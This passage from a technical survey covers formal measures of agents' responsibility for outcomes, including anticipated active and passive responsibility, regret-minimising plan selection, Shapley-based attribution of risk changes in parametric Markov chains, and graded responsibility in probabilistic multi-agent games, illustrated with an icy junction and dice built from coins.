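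Only a vehicle that never moves is certain to avoid responsibility for a collision, but it also never crosses. Whatever its plan, vehicle 1 may bear some responsibility for failing to cross, because whenever it moves, vehicle 2 might move at the same moment, and vehicle 1 would then have crossed if it had chosen differently.

Avoiding only active responsibility would be much easier. Parker and colleagues prove that every agent has a plan under which it does not anticipate agentive active responsibility for a given outcome. They suggest that developers could formally verify this property as a step towards provably safe planning agents. At the junction, however, every plan meets this standard for collisions, including driving straight out. Passive responsibility is the more useful test because, if an agent can prevent an avoidable outcome by itself, the plans under which it does not anticipate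 passive responsibility for that outcome are exactly those that guarantee prevention.

### Coordination without communication

Avoiding passive responsibility can also help when no single agent can prevent the outcome. Parker and colleagues describe two agents that cannot move around, so each can lift only the table next to it, and the goal is to have both tables lifted. If the first agent lifts its table and the second does nothing, the first could not have prevented the failure, so it is not passively responsible. If the first agent does nothing, the second might lift its table, and the first would then be responsible for the failure. The first agent therefore has to lift its table to rule out being responsible. The same reasoning applies to the second agent, so both tables are lifted without any communication.

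The coordination theorem generalises this. If every agent follows a plan for which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for an outcome, that outcome occurs only if it was unavoidable.

To see why, suppose the agents start with any combination of plans that avoids the outcome and switch to their responsibility-avoiding plans one at a time. If a switch brought about the outcome, the agent that switched would be passively responsible, because it could have avoided the outcome by keeping its previous plan. But its new plan rules out passive responsibility, so no switch can bring about the outcome, and the outcome is still absent after every agent has switched.

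Parker and colleagues conclude that agents who avoid anticipated responsibility can often guarantee that a bad outcome does not occur. How often depends on whether each agent has a suitable plan, meaning one that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other agents do and whichever start state is real. In matching pennies neither player has such a plan, because whichever side a player chooses, the other might choose the opposite side, and switching would then have avoided the mismatch. The theorem is true of this game but doesn't help its players, and it doesn't help vehicle 1 get across the junction either.

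The theorem also requires all the agents to try to avoid responsibility for the same outcome. The icy road fits into this model if the ice is treated as a further agent that decides whether each vehicle's brakes work. A vehicle that brakes then anticipates no responsibility for a crash, because if its brakes fail and the other vehicle doesn't stop, they would have crashed even if it hadn't braked. This result is sensible and more informative than forward responsibility, which was zero for both vehicles. But the ice represents chance and doesn't try to avoid responsibility, so the theorem gives no guarantee, and the crash probability is still 0.12 when both vehicles brake.

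### Checking a plan by computer

One can show that a plan anticipates passive responsibility by giving a start state, plans for the other agents, and one alternative plan for the agent itself. A computer can quickly simulate both of the agent's plans and check that the outcome occurs under the original but not under the alternative. Finding such an example may be hard, because Parker and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP. The same is true of anticipating contributive responsibility. For the two active kinds, they show that a polynomial number of answers to NP questions is enough to decide whether a plan anticipates responsibility.

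These results apply to checking a given plan. An agent would also like to find a plan under which it anticipates no responsibility, but Parker and colleagues leave this problem open. It looks harder, because the plan has to avoid responsibility whatever the other agents do.

The results also assume that plans are reasonably short compared with the description of the problem. Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, drop this assumption in a closely related model, where the agent counts everything that might happen up to a given horizon, which can be exponentially longer than the description. The checks are then PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

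Parker and colleagues also outline how to use existing planning software. Most planners accept problems written in a standard format, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and search for actions that reach a goal. To test a plan for passive responsibility, the user gives the planner two copies of the world. The agent follows its plan in the first copy and may do anything in the second, while the other agents must act identically in both. The planner then searches for a case where the bad outcome occurs in the first copy but not in the second. If it finds one, the plan may make the agent passively responsible. The test takes one search for each possible start state.

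PDDL cannot express every outcome that the underlying logic can, because it does not allow one temporal operator inside another. Parker and colleagues think PDDL still covers the vast majority of realistic cases. They had not yet built a full implementation to test the method on real planning problems.

### Strategies that respond to events

A driver at a junction would usually wait to see whether the other vehicle goes first. Strategies allow this, but fixed plans do not. A vehicle that waits until vehicle 2 has crossed before moving will never collide with it, and still has a chance of getting across.

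*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) extends anticipation to strategies. Its model has one agent, and everything else is the agent's environment, which also has a strategy and may respond to what the agent does. A separate formula specifies which environment strategies are possible.

Their *weak* passive responsibility is the counterpart of Parker and colleagues' notion. An agent anticipates it if its strategy would lead to the outcome against some possible environment where another strategy would avoid it. *Strong* passive responsibility, which is new, also requires that other strategy to be at least as good against every other possible environment. Such an agent has no excuse, because it had no reason to prefer its strategy.

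De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a plant that should get water exactly once and may be rained on. An agent that never waters the plant anticipates weak responsibility for failure, since watering it once would have worked if no rain fell. The agent does not anticipate strong responsibility, because leaving the plant alone is the better choice if it rains once. An agent that waters the plant both day and night does anticipate strong responsibility, because it is certain to fail, whereas never watering would succeed if it rained once.

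The two notions correspond to established concepts in strategy synthesis, the automatic construction of strategies. An agent avoids anticipating weak responsibility if and only if its strategy is *dominant*, meaning that it avoids the outcome against every environment where some strategy could. It avoids anticipating strong responsibility if and only if its strategy is *best-effort*, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well against every environment and better against some. Best-effort strategies always exist, but dominant ones rarely do, so an agent often cannot avoid anticipating weak responsibility.

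One reason is that the environment can respond to anything the agent does. Suppose the agent should keep the plant dry and can also open or close the curtains. Unless the specification excludes it, there is a possible environment in which it rains only when the curtains are open, so an agent that leaves them open anticipates weak responsibility for a wet plant. Closing them doesn't help, because in another possible environment it rains only when they are closed. Neither choice leads the agent to anticipate strong responsibility, since neither is better in all weather. This seems right, and it supports De Giacomo and colleagues' view that the strong notion is more useful for designing agents.

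However, the coordination theorem no longer holds for strong responsibility. In matching pennies, heads and tails are both best-effort choices, so neither player anticipates strong responsibility for a mismatch. If one chooses heads and the other tails, the mismatch occurs even though both avoided strong responsibility. Agents can always avoid strong responsibility, but this guarantees much less than avoiding weak responsibility. If they avoid the weak kind, an avoidable outcome will not occur, but they may have no way to do so. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the analysis of several responsibility-aware agents to future work.

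The test for weak responsibility resembles the one with two copies of the world. The algorithm translates the outcome into an automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and determines whether the outcome has occurred. It then searches for two runs, one in which the agent follows its strategy and the outcome occurs, and another in which the agent departs from the strategy and the outcome doesn't occur. The environment has to behave the same way in both runs only until the agent's actions differ.

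For strong responsibility, the algorithm solves a game between the agent and the environment. It finds the situations where the agent can guarantee avoiding the outcome and those where it can avoid the outcome only if the environment behaves favorably. A best-effort strategy must avoid the outcome whenever it reaches a situation where this can be guaranteed, and must keep success possible where it depends on the environment.

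Both tests take time polynomial in the size of the strategy. Testing for weak responsibility is PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula for the outcome, and testing for strong responsibility can take time doubly exponential in that size. Either test can also take time doubly exponential in the size of the formula that specifies the environment. These are worst cases, and many outcomes of practical interest are simple. For example, "a collision occurs at some point" needs an automaton with only two states.

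De Giacomo and colleagues call what they measure causal responsibility. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) consider that term confusing and prefer "strategic responsibility". In their theory, a doctor who stays away can be strategically responsible for a patient's death, but doing nothing is never an actual cause. By the same reasoning, the vehicle that waits forever is responsible for not crossing because it chose to wait, although none of its actions caused this.

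### Several outcomes at once

A vehicle that waits forever avoids all responsibility for a collision but is responsible for never crossing. To choose sensibly, it has to consider both outcomes together and rank them by importance.

Grandi and colleagues show that an agent often can't choose between its plans by comparing their best or worst possible results. Suppose several agents could empty a bin. The best case is an empty bin whether or not a particular agent helps, so an agent that looks only at best cases has no reason to act. An agent that considers responsibility does have a reason, because it would be passively responsible if it did nothing and nobody else emptied the bin. Worst cases can also be the same under every plan. If children can snatch toys from one another, a childcare robot's worst case may be equally bad whatever it does, but the robot can still avoid responsibility for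 taking toys itself.

An agent can end up with a worse plan if it chooses the one that could make it responsible for the fewest or least serious failures. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) gives an example in which a cleaning robot has five tasks and a customer may get in its way. One strategy always completes four tasks, but the customer's behaviour determines whether the robot misses the windows, the litter or the floor. Another strategy always completes three and misses the litter and the floor. The robot could have done each missed task by acting differently, so the better strategy could make it responsible for three kinds of failure and the worse one for only two.

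It makes more sense to judge each run separately. The agent compares what happened with what one particular alternative would have achieved if the others had behaved the same way. This comparison also limits what the agent is responsible for. If the robot had time either to water the plants or to empty the bins, and did neither, it is responsible for one omission or the other, but not for both together, because no single alternative would have achieved both.

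The plan's anticipated regret is the worst such comparison over all runs. Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, tested agents that minimise it. In each trial, two agents each chose one of four actions, and a random draw determined which of four values each pair of actions would satisfy. The values had weights of 40, 10, 0 and −50. An agent's score was the total weight of the satisfied values minus that of the violated ones, so it could range from −100 to 100. Parker ran 100,000 trials for each pairing of agent types.

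The table gives the first agent's average score. "Consistent" regret compares a run with a single alternative. "Simple" regret counts every value the agent could have changed, even if it could not have changed them all at once. In the conflicting case, the agents disagreed about which of two values was worth 40 and which was worth nothing.

| How the agents choose | Shared values, same type of partner | Shared values, random partner | Conflicting values, same type of partner | Conflicting values, random partner |
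|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 33.2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Worst case | 14.6 | 12.3 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Simple regret | 19.5 | 13.1 | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| Consistent regret | 21.9 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 13.7 |

Agents that looked at best cases did very well together when they shared the same values, presumably because both were aiming for the same result. They did worst with a random partner, where consistent regret did best. Planning together was far better than any of these methods, so avoiding responsibility is a poor substitute for communication when agents can communicate. A planner that chose both actions to help whichever agent was worse off averaged 48.5 with shared values and 44.4 with conflicting ones. The experiment is very simple, with single-step plans in random worlds, and Parker describes it as preliminary.

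In their 2024 paper, Parker and colleagues use excuses to explain the link between regret and responsibility. An agent may offer an excuse when someone points to a better alternative. A *weak* excuse is some possible behaviour by the others against which the agent's strategy would have done better than that alternative. A *strong* excuse also requires the margin to be at least as large as the one by which the strategy actually did worse.

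Strong excuses sound more convincing but lead in circles. Suppose the robot has three strategies and the customer can behave in three ways, with these numbers of completed tasks:

| | Customer's behaviour A | Customer's behaviour B | Customer's behaviour C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the robot chooses strategy 2 and the customer behaves in way A, the robot completes three fewer tasks than it would have with strategy 1. Strategy 2 never beats strategy 1 by more than two tasks, so the robot has no strong excuse and apparently should have chosen strategy 1. The same argument favours strategy 2 over strategy 3 and strategy 3 over strategy 1, so the robot has no strong excuse whichever of the three it chooses. Parker and colleagues therefore work with weak excuses.

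The paper proves that the strategies with the least anticipated passive responsibility are exactly those that minimise worst-case regret. If weak excuses count, the strategies with the least anticipated responsibility are exactly the non-dominated ones, where no alternative is always at least as good and sometimes better. At least one strategy always meets both conditions, so an agent can minimise responsibility with and without excuses at once. The paper describes such strategies as minimising an agent's "expected degree of responsibility". "Expected" here means the worst responsibility that the agent could incur, not an average, because the model has no probabilities.

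With only one outcome, minimising regret may not narrow the agent's choice. Unless the agent has a dominant strategy, every strategy has the same worst case, in which the agent is responsible.

### One improbable history is enough

All these methods give an unlikely run the same weight as a likely one. Suppose a vehicle can either brake or swerve onto the verge. Braking often fails on the ice, while swerving fails only if someone is standing on the verge, perhaps one time in a million. Each plan fails in some runs where the other would have worked. The vehicle therefore anticipates passive responsibility for an accident under either plan, and the methods give it no reason to prefer swerving, even though swerving is almost always safe.

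Minimising regret can even lead an agent to choose the worse strategy. Suppose one cleaning strategy completes all five tasks on 99 days out of 100 and none on the remaining day, while another completes three every day. The first strategy's worst regret is three tasks and the second's is two, so an agent minimising regret would choose the second, although the first completes 4.95 tasks a day on average. Parker and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, noting that a strategy with more regret in the worst case may have much less overall, but that "overall" is difficult to define without likelihoods. For some applications, they think it may be better to require only that a strategy is non-dominated, a condition both cleaning strategies meet.

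Requiring responsibility in *every* possible run would be too lenient. A vehicle that drives straight out would then anticipate no responsibility for a collision, since the other vehicle might stop. Parker and colleagues found little use for this version.

A modeller can exclude unlikely possibilities by hand, but the answer may then depend on which ones they exclude. Vehicle 1 may be 99.9% sure that vehicle 2 has already crossed, but it still anticipates responsibility for a collision if it plans to move. If the modeller deletes the start state in which vehicle 2 is still waiting, vehicle 1 anticipates no responsibility under the same plan. Probabilities allow a graded answer, as in the measures of Mu and Najib.

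## How is a change in risk divided among the parameters of a Markov chain?

In a probabilistic model, we can measure responsibility by how much a choice changes the probability of a bad outcome. In *Responsibility Attribution in Parameterized Markovian Models*, Baier and colleagues apply this idea to systems with adjustable parameters. Suppose a network's fault rate is acceptable under one setting of its parameters but too high under another. If several parameters differ between the settings, an engineer may want to know how much each contributes to the increase.

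### A die made from three coins

In a parametric Markov chain, the formula for each transition probability is a polynomial in the parameters, or one polynomial divided by another. A setting of the parameters is admissible if all the formulas give values between 0 and 1 and the probabilities of the transitions from each state add up to 1. Every admissible setting produces an ordinary Markov chain.

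Baier and colleagues' example is based on a method that the computer scientists Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao published in 1976 for simulating a fair die with a fair coin. The parametric version uses three coins, which land heads with probabilities *x*, *y* and *z*. If the first coin lands heads, the result will be a one, two or three, and the second coin is flipped next. If the second coin lands tails, the third determines whether the result is a two or a three. If the second coin lands heads, the third gives a one if it lands tails and returns the process to the second coin if it lands heads. Fours, fives and sixes are produced similarly when the first coin lands tails.

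Let *q* be the probability of rolling a one when the second coin is about to be flipped. The second coin has to land heads, and then the third coin either settles on a one or returns the process to the same point, so

*q* = *y* [(1 − *z*) + *zq*].

Solving for *q* and multiplying by *x* for the first coin gives the probability of a one:

*f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *xy*(1 − *z*) / (1 − *yz*).

With three fair coins this is 1/6, as it should be.

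The same method works for any parametric Markov chain. Each state has one linear equation, and solving the equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the result is always a ratio of polynomials. The denominator comes from loops. The icy junction has no loops, so its crash probability, (1 − 0.8*x*)(1 − 0.4*y*), is a polynomial.

The formula can become very long. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) gives the example of a system that has to get through *n* steps, each with its own failure probability. Its chance of success is the product of *n* simple factors, but expanding that product gives a sum of 2ⁿ terms. The formula is still manageable for many realistic models. For a circuit with about 300,000 states, it had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute.

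### Rules for dividing the change

Now suppose someone replaces the first two coins, so that *x* rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and *y* falls from 1/2 to 1/4, while *z* stays at 1/2. The probability of a one falls from 1/6 to 3/28, a change of −5/84, or about −0.060. An attribution scheme is a rule that divides such a change among the parameters. Baier and colleagues require it to satisfy six axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
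|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole change. |
| Dummy | A parameter that never affects the probability gets a share of 0. |
| Symmetry | Renaming or reordering the parameters does not alter their shares. |
| Linearity | If one quantity is a weighted sum of two others, so are the shares. For example, a coin's share for "a one or a two" is its share for a one plus its share for a two. |
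| Non-negativity | If raising a parameter never lowers the probability, and the parameter rises, its share is not negative. |
| Affine scale invariance | Measuring a parameter on a different scale does not alter the shares. For example, it makes no difference whether a coin's parameter is its probability of heads or of tails. |

The simplest method multiplies each parameter's change by its derivative at the old setting, but this is reliable only for small changes. The derivative measures how strongly the probability responds to a tiny change in the parameter. With fair coins, it is 1/3 for *x* and 4/9 for *y*. Since *x* rises by 1/4 and *y* falls by 1/4, their shares would be 1/12 and −1/9. These add up to −1/36, less than half of the actual change, so the method violates efficiency.

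The *Aumann-Shapley* scheme, named after the economists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, uses derivatives all the way from the old setting to the new one. Write *a* for the old setting and *b* for the new one. The share of parameter *i* is

ASᵢ = (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)(*a* + *t*(*b* − *a*)) d*t*.

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, all the parameters move together in a straight line from *a* to *b*. The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the parameter moves.

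The *Shapley-Shubik* scheme moves the parameters one at a time. It applies the ordinary Shapley value, with parameters in place of agents. Let *c*(*J*) be the probability when the parameters in the set *J* have their new values and the rest have their old ones. With *n* parameters, the share of parameter *i* is

ShSᵢ = Σ [|*J*|! (*n* − |*J*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*c*(*J* ∪ {*i*}) − *c*(*J*)],

where the sum runs over all sets *J* that do not contain *i*. This is the average effect of changing parameter *i*, over all the orders in which the parameters could change.

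### Working out the shares

In the dice example *z* stays at 1/2, so the formula simplifies to *xy*/(2 − *y*). After a fraction *t* of the journey, *x* is (2 + *t*)/4 and *y* is (2 − *t*)/4. The Aumann-Shapley shares are

AS for *x*: ¼ ∫₀¹ (2 − *t*)/(6 + *t*) d*t* = 2 ln(7/6) − 1/4 ≈ 0.058

AS for *y*: −2 ∫₀¹ (2 + *t*)/(6 + *t*)² d*t* = 4/21 − 2 ln(7/6) ≈ −0.118.

The logarithms cancel when the shares are added, leaving exactly −5/84.

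The Shapley-Shubik scheme needs only the probabilities at intermediate settings. Changing *x* alone raises the probability of a one to 1/4, and changing *y* alone lowers it to 1/14. The table shows the shares for each order, for the average of the two orders, and for the straight line:

| How the parameters move | Share of *x* | Share of *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* first, then *y* | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | −1/7 ≈ −0.143 |
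| *y* first, then *x* | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 | −2/21 ≈ −0.095 |
| Average of both orders (Shapley-Shubik) | 5/84 ≈ 0.060 | −5/42 ≈ −0.119 |
| Together in a straight line (Aumann-Shapley) | ≈ 0.058 | ≈ −0.118 |

The third coin gets 0 every time because its parameter did not move.

If rolling a one meant that a machine failed, the machine would have become safer overall. The change in *x* made failure more likely, but the change in *y* more than made up for it. Someone who looked only at the total, and not at the shares, might credit both changes with the improvement.

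Both schemes use *path attribution*, which follows one or more paths from the old setting to the new one and adds up each parameter's effect along the way. Not all path schemes satisfy the symmetry axiom, although Baier and colleagues state that they all satisfy all six axioms. Suppose the probability is *xy* and both parameters rise from 0 to 1. If *x* moves first, the probability stays at 0 until *y* moves, so *y* gets the entire change even though the two parameters have identical roles. Averaging over all the orders or moving the parameters together restores symmetry.

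The axioms do not determine which path to use. Economists can single out either scheme by adding one more axiom, at least for quantities that never fall as the parameters rise. But Baier and colleagues think these added axioms have no natural meaning for Markov chains, and they suggest choosing paths that could happen in reality. The straight line is unsuitable if the parameters cannot all change at once, and the Shapley-Shubik scheme is unsuitable if a parameter cannot jump to its new value in one step. In the dice example the two schemes almost agree, but the share of *x* is more than twice as large when *x* changes first as when *y* does. Averaging over orders that never happened may therefore be misleading if the actual order is known.

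### Comparing a share with a limit

The main theorem is about whether a computer can always determine if a parameter's share is at least a given fraction *r*. With the Shapley-Shubik scheme it can, because every intermediate probability is a fraction and so the share is too. However, the number of settings to evaluate doubles with each additional parameter.

The Aumann-Shapley scheme is harder because the integral of a ratio of polynomials can contain logarithms and arctangents. A computer can calculate these to any number of digits, so if the share differs from *r*, the difference will eventually show up. But if the two are equal, the calculation will never settle the question, because agreement so far doesn't rule out a difference in later digits.

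A theorem that the mathematician Alan Baker proved in the 1960s solves this problem. It concerns sums of the form

Λ = β₀ + β₁ log α₁ + … + βₘ log αₘ,

where all the α's and β's are algebraic numbers, meaning roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Baker showed that such a sum is either exactly zero or further from zero than a bound that one can calculate in advance.

The algorithm first splits the ratio of polynomials into simple fractions and integrates each one. Arctangents can be rewritten as logarithms of complex numbers, so the share minus *r* has the form of Λ. The algorithm then calculates Λ precisely enough to distinguish zero from anything beyond Baker's bound. If Λ is not zero, its sign shows whether the share is above or below the limit. In the dice example, the share of *x* is 0.0583014 to seven decimal places, just above a limit of 0.0583.

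The algorithm must also check that every setting on the path is admissible and that the formula is defined there. The dice formula is undefined when *y* and *z* are both 1, because the second and third coins then always land heads and the process can loop forever.

The theorem covers any quantity that is a ratio of polynomials in the parameters. Baier and colleagues prove that this includes:

- the probability of a property expressed in probabilistic temporal logic, such as "no fault until shutdown"
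- the probability of an *ω-regular* property, which may concern endless runs, such as "the server answers infinitely often"
- the expected reward, with or without discounting, collected before the system reaches a target that it is certain to reach
- the variance of that reward

The paper's abstract also mentions long-run average rewards, which the proof does not discuss. These should qualify as long as no transition appears or disappears when the parameters change, because the average also comes from solving linear equations. The same condition matters for other properties with no time limit. For example, a system with a constant positive chance of failing at each step will eventually fail with probability 1. The probability of eventual failure therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as that chance rises above zero, and it has no derivative at the jump.

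The theorem guarantees an answer, but the known bounds lead to an exponential algorithm, and nobody has shown whether the problem requires one. Baier and colleagues expect that approximating the integral will be enough in practice.

Newer methods may make this possible for much larger models. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) write in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* that exact tools for finding the best parameter values rarely handle more than a few dozen parameters. Their method estimates derivatives by simulating runs, without storing the whole model. For each run, it adds up the derivatives of the logarithms of the transition probabilities and multiplies the sum by the run's reward. If the reward is 1 for rolling a one and 0 otherwise, each run that ends in a one contributes 1/*x* to the derivative for *x*, since the first coin must have landed heads once. With fair coins,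 a sixth of the runs contribute 2 and the rest contribute 0, so the average is 1/3, which is the correct derivative. They use these estimates to optimise parameters, but averaging the estimates along a straight line would give the Aumann-Shapley shares. The method requires runs to end with probability 1.

### Using the shares to plan

Baier and colleagues classify their measure as backward-looking, but the formulas also apply to changes that haven't happened. An agent could take the present setting as *a* and a planned setting as *b*, then calculate how much each of its adjustments would add to the risk. If the agent controls several parameters, it can add up their Aumann-Shapley shares. The sum equals the share that a single parameter would receive if it moved them all together.

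The result depends heavily on the baseline, the setting from which the change is measured. Suppose the second vehicle at the icy junction always brakes and the first plans to brake with probability one half, so that the probability of a crash is 0.36. If the first vehicle would otherwise never brake, the plan reduces the risk from 0.6, and the vehicle's share is −0.24. If it would otherwise always brake, the plan raises the risk from 0.12, and its share is +0.24. An agent that had to keep its share below some limit could therefore comply by choosing a reckless baseline.

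In economics, the obvious baseline is often that nobody produces anything. Baier and colleagues point out in their survey that parametric models may have no such zero point. Even when zero is allowed, it may not be neutral, since setting both parameters to zero at the junction means that neither vehicle ever brakes. The baseline could be present practice, a legal standard or the safest achievable setting, but the axioms provide no basis for choosing among them.

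Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they use the Aumann-Shapley formula, under the name *Integrated Gradients*, to measure how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), changing only the baseline led to a noticeably different explanation of the same forecast. A variable can seem important just because its value is far from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that researchers should always report the baseline and path they used. For an agent that has to limit its responsibility, someone else would have to choose the baseline, because reporting it would not be enough.

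A parameter's share is also a poor guide to how changing that parameter further would affect the risk. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability *x*, and a failure occurs if it lands heads and then tails. The risk is then *x*(1 − *x*). When *x* rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the risk rises from 0.09 to 0.24, so *x* has a share of +0.15. But raising *x* again, to 0.8, would reduce the risk to 0.16.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. If attributions satisfy efficiency and linearity, someone who knows only a model's attributions can do no better than guess whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. The theorem assumes a class of models as flexible as neural networks, so it doesn't apply directly to a Markov chain with a known formula. But the paper also studies a simple family of polynomials,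 and in that setting the sign of the attribution was misleading more than a quarter of the time.

They recommend evaluating the model directly instead, which a planner with a parametric Markov chain can easily do by calculating the risk of each setting it is considering. The planner can also find which settings keep the risk below a limit, a problem known as parameter synthesis. To keep the crash probability at the junction to at most 0.3, the first vehicle must brake with probability at least 0.625 if the second always brakes, and at least 0.875 if the second never does. Jansen and colleagues report that finding a suitable setting is hard in general, but takes polynomial time when the number of parameters is fixed. Attribution is still useful for dividing a change among several agents, but it is an indirect way to find a safe plan.

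All these calculations require knowing the whole model, including the parameters that don't change. If the third coin in the dice example landed heads with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the Shapley-Shubik share of *x* would be only 0.015, about a quarter of its previous value. The third coin's share would still be 0, although its bias makes a large difference to the result. An agent that misjudges such a fixed parameter will also misjudge its own share, and it can't detect the mistake from the shares.

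The parameters must also be able to vary independently. Suppose a vehicle turns left with probability *p*, turns right with probability *r*, and otherwise goes straight. If it changes from *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.8 to *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, the Shapley-Shubik scheme uses the setting where both are 0.8, which is impossible because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The Aumann-Shapley scheme still works, since the sum stays at 0.9 along the line between the old and new values. However, it gives separate shares to *p* and *r*, even though one vehicle chose both. Mu and Najib, whose parameters encode the agents' strategies, assign responsibility to the agents themselves.

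## How large is each agent's share when several agents act under uncertainty?

The two vehicles at the icy junction act at the same moment, and whether their brakes work then depends on chance. The risk of a crash depends on both strategies and on the ice, so it isn't obvious how much of it to assign to each vehicle. Of two measures for concurrent stochastic games, one expresses active and passive responsibility as fractions, and the other uses the Shapley value to divide the avoidable risk.

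### Active and passive responsibility as fractions

Mu, Najib and Oren (2025), in *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, start from Parker and colleagues' yes-or-no definitions of responsibility. In the paper's example, someone repeatedly throws a ball to two agents, who can each try to catch it or skip. If both try, they collide; if both skip, the ball drops; and if only one tries, that agent scores. The first agent skips with probability *x*₁ and the second with probability *x*₂.

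The degree of *active* responsibility is the fraction of the outcome's probability that comes from runs in which the agent acts as planned. Suppose the plan is for both agents to skip, and the outcome is that the first agent catches nothing. The first agent skips in every run with this outcome, so that agent's degree is 1. If the outcome were unavoidable, the degree would be 0.

The degree of *passive* responsibility is a fraction of the probability that the outcome does *not* occur. It counts the runs in which all the other agents act as planned, so that only the agent in question can have made the difference. Suppose both agents plan to catch, and the outcome is a collision. If the second agent goes for the ball, the first can avoid a collision only by skipping, and this combination has probability *x*₁(1 − *x*₂). The first agent's degree is therefore

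*x*₁(1 − *x*₂) / [1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)].

If both agents skip with the same probability *x*, this simplifies to (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x*), which is 1/3 when *x* is 1/2. (The paper's worked example prints a different formula, which wrongly includes the probability of a collision in the denominator. The two agree when *x* is 1/2.)

Mu and colleagues also introduce PATL+R, a logic for stating limits on these degrees. It adds expected rewards and degrees of responsibility to probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL), which is used to state that a coalition can keep the probability of an outcome above or below some value. For example, a PATL+R formula can express that the first agent's passive responsibility for a collision at the next throw is at most 0.3. If both agents skip with the same probability, this is true when that probability is at least 4/7.

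However, the passive degree is a poor target for an agent that wants to act responsibly. Suppose the second agent skips half the time. If the first agent raises its probability of skipping from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of a collision falls from 0.45 to 0.05, but the first agent's passive degree rises from 0.09 to 0.47. Before the throw, the first agent could bring its degree down to 0 by always going for the ball, its most dangerous strategy. A higher degree for an agent that usually skips may make sense after a collision, because that agent had an easy alternative.

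The active degree has a different fault. It can be positive for an agent with no influence on the outcome. The second agent can't affect whether the first one makes a catch. But if the plan is for both to skip, a fraction *x*₂ of the outcome's probability comes from runs in which the second agent skips, so its active degree for the first agent's missed catch is *x*₂. Under Parker and colleagues' definition, the second agent would not be actively responsible.

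On the icy road, each vehicle's active degree depends on what "avoidable" means. If it means that some joint plan is certain to avoid the crash, both vehicles have degree 0, because braking may fail. The paper's algorithm requires only that some run avoids the crash, and it gives both vehicles degree 1 if neither brakes. Under both definitions, the degrees don't depend on which vehicle has the better brakes.

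### Counting runs

Mu and Oren (2024), in *Measuring Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems*, also apply similar fractions to contributive responsibility, and compare three ways of calculating them. The *proportional* measure counts runs, the *probabilistic* measure weights each run by its probability, and the *entropy* measure is based on how fast the number of runs grows with their length. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, summarise the approach but use slightly different denominators.

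A repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players cooperate or defect in each round, serves as a test case for the measures. One outcome is equivalent to the second player cooperating at least once within a certain number of rounds. In the 2024 paper, the first player defects with probability 1/4. Its active degree for this outcome is 1/4 under the probabilistic measure and 1/2 under the proportional measure, although nothing it does affects whether the second player cooperates.

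The entropy measure is meant for very long runs, where many probabilities approach 0 or 1. If *L*ₙ is the set of runs of length *n* with some property, the entropy of the property is the limit, as *n* grows, of

log₂(1 + |*L*ₙ|) / *n*.

(If the values don't converge, the definition takes the largest value they keep returning to.) The prisoner's dilemma has four combinations of actions per round, so the entropy of the set of all its runs is 2. If the players must make the same choice in every round, only two combinations remain and the entropy is 1. If they only have to make different choices at least once every hundred rounds, the entropy is almost 2. The second requirement is easier to meet, but when both players choose at random, the probability of meeting either one forever is 0.

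This problem arises only in the limit. Over 1,000 rounds, the probability of meeting the first requirement is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the probability of meeting the second is almost 1, so ordinary probabilities distinguish them when the horizon is finite. Entropy also depends only on which runs are possible. A player who cooperates 99% of the time and one who cooperates 1% of the time can have the same entropy, so the measure is unsuitable for an agent that wants to reduce a risk without eliminating it.

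### Dividing the avoidable risk

Mu and Najib instead ask how much lower the risk could have been if some of the agents had acted differently. They begin with a yes-or-no test from legal theory called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An agent passes the test if it belongs to a group whose strategies together guarantee the outcome but would not do so without that agent's strategy. When neither vehicle brakes, both pass. But if either vehicle braked on even one approach in a thousand, no group's strategies would guarantee a crash, so neither vehicle would count as responsible.

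A graded measure avoids this jump. For each coalition *A*, the members keep to the strategies they actually follow, while all other agents cooperate to make the outcome as unlikely as possible. The coalition's worth, *v*(*A*), is the probability that the outcome still occurs. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, calculated from these worths.

Degrees of responsibility can't be negative. Each time another agent joins the coalition and keeps to its actual strategy, the agents outside lose one way of reducing the risk, so the lowest achievable probability stays the same or rises.

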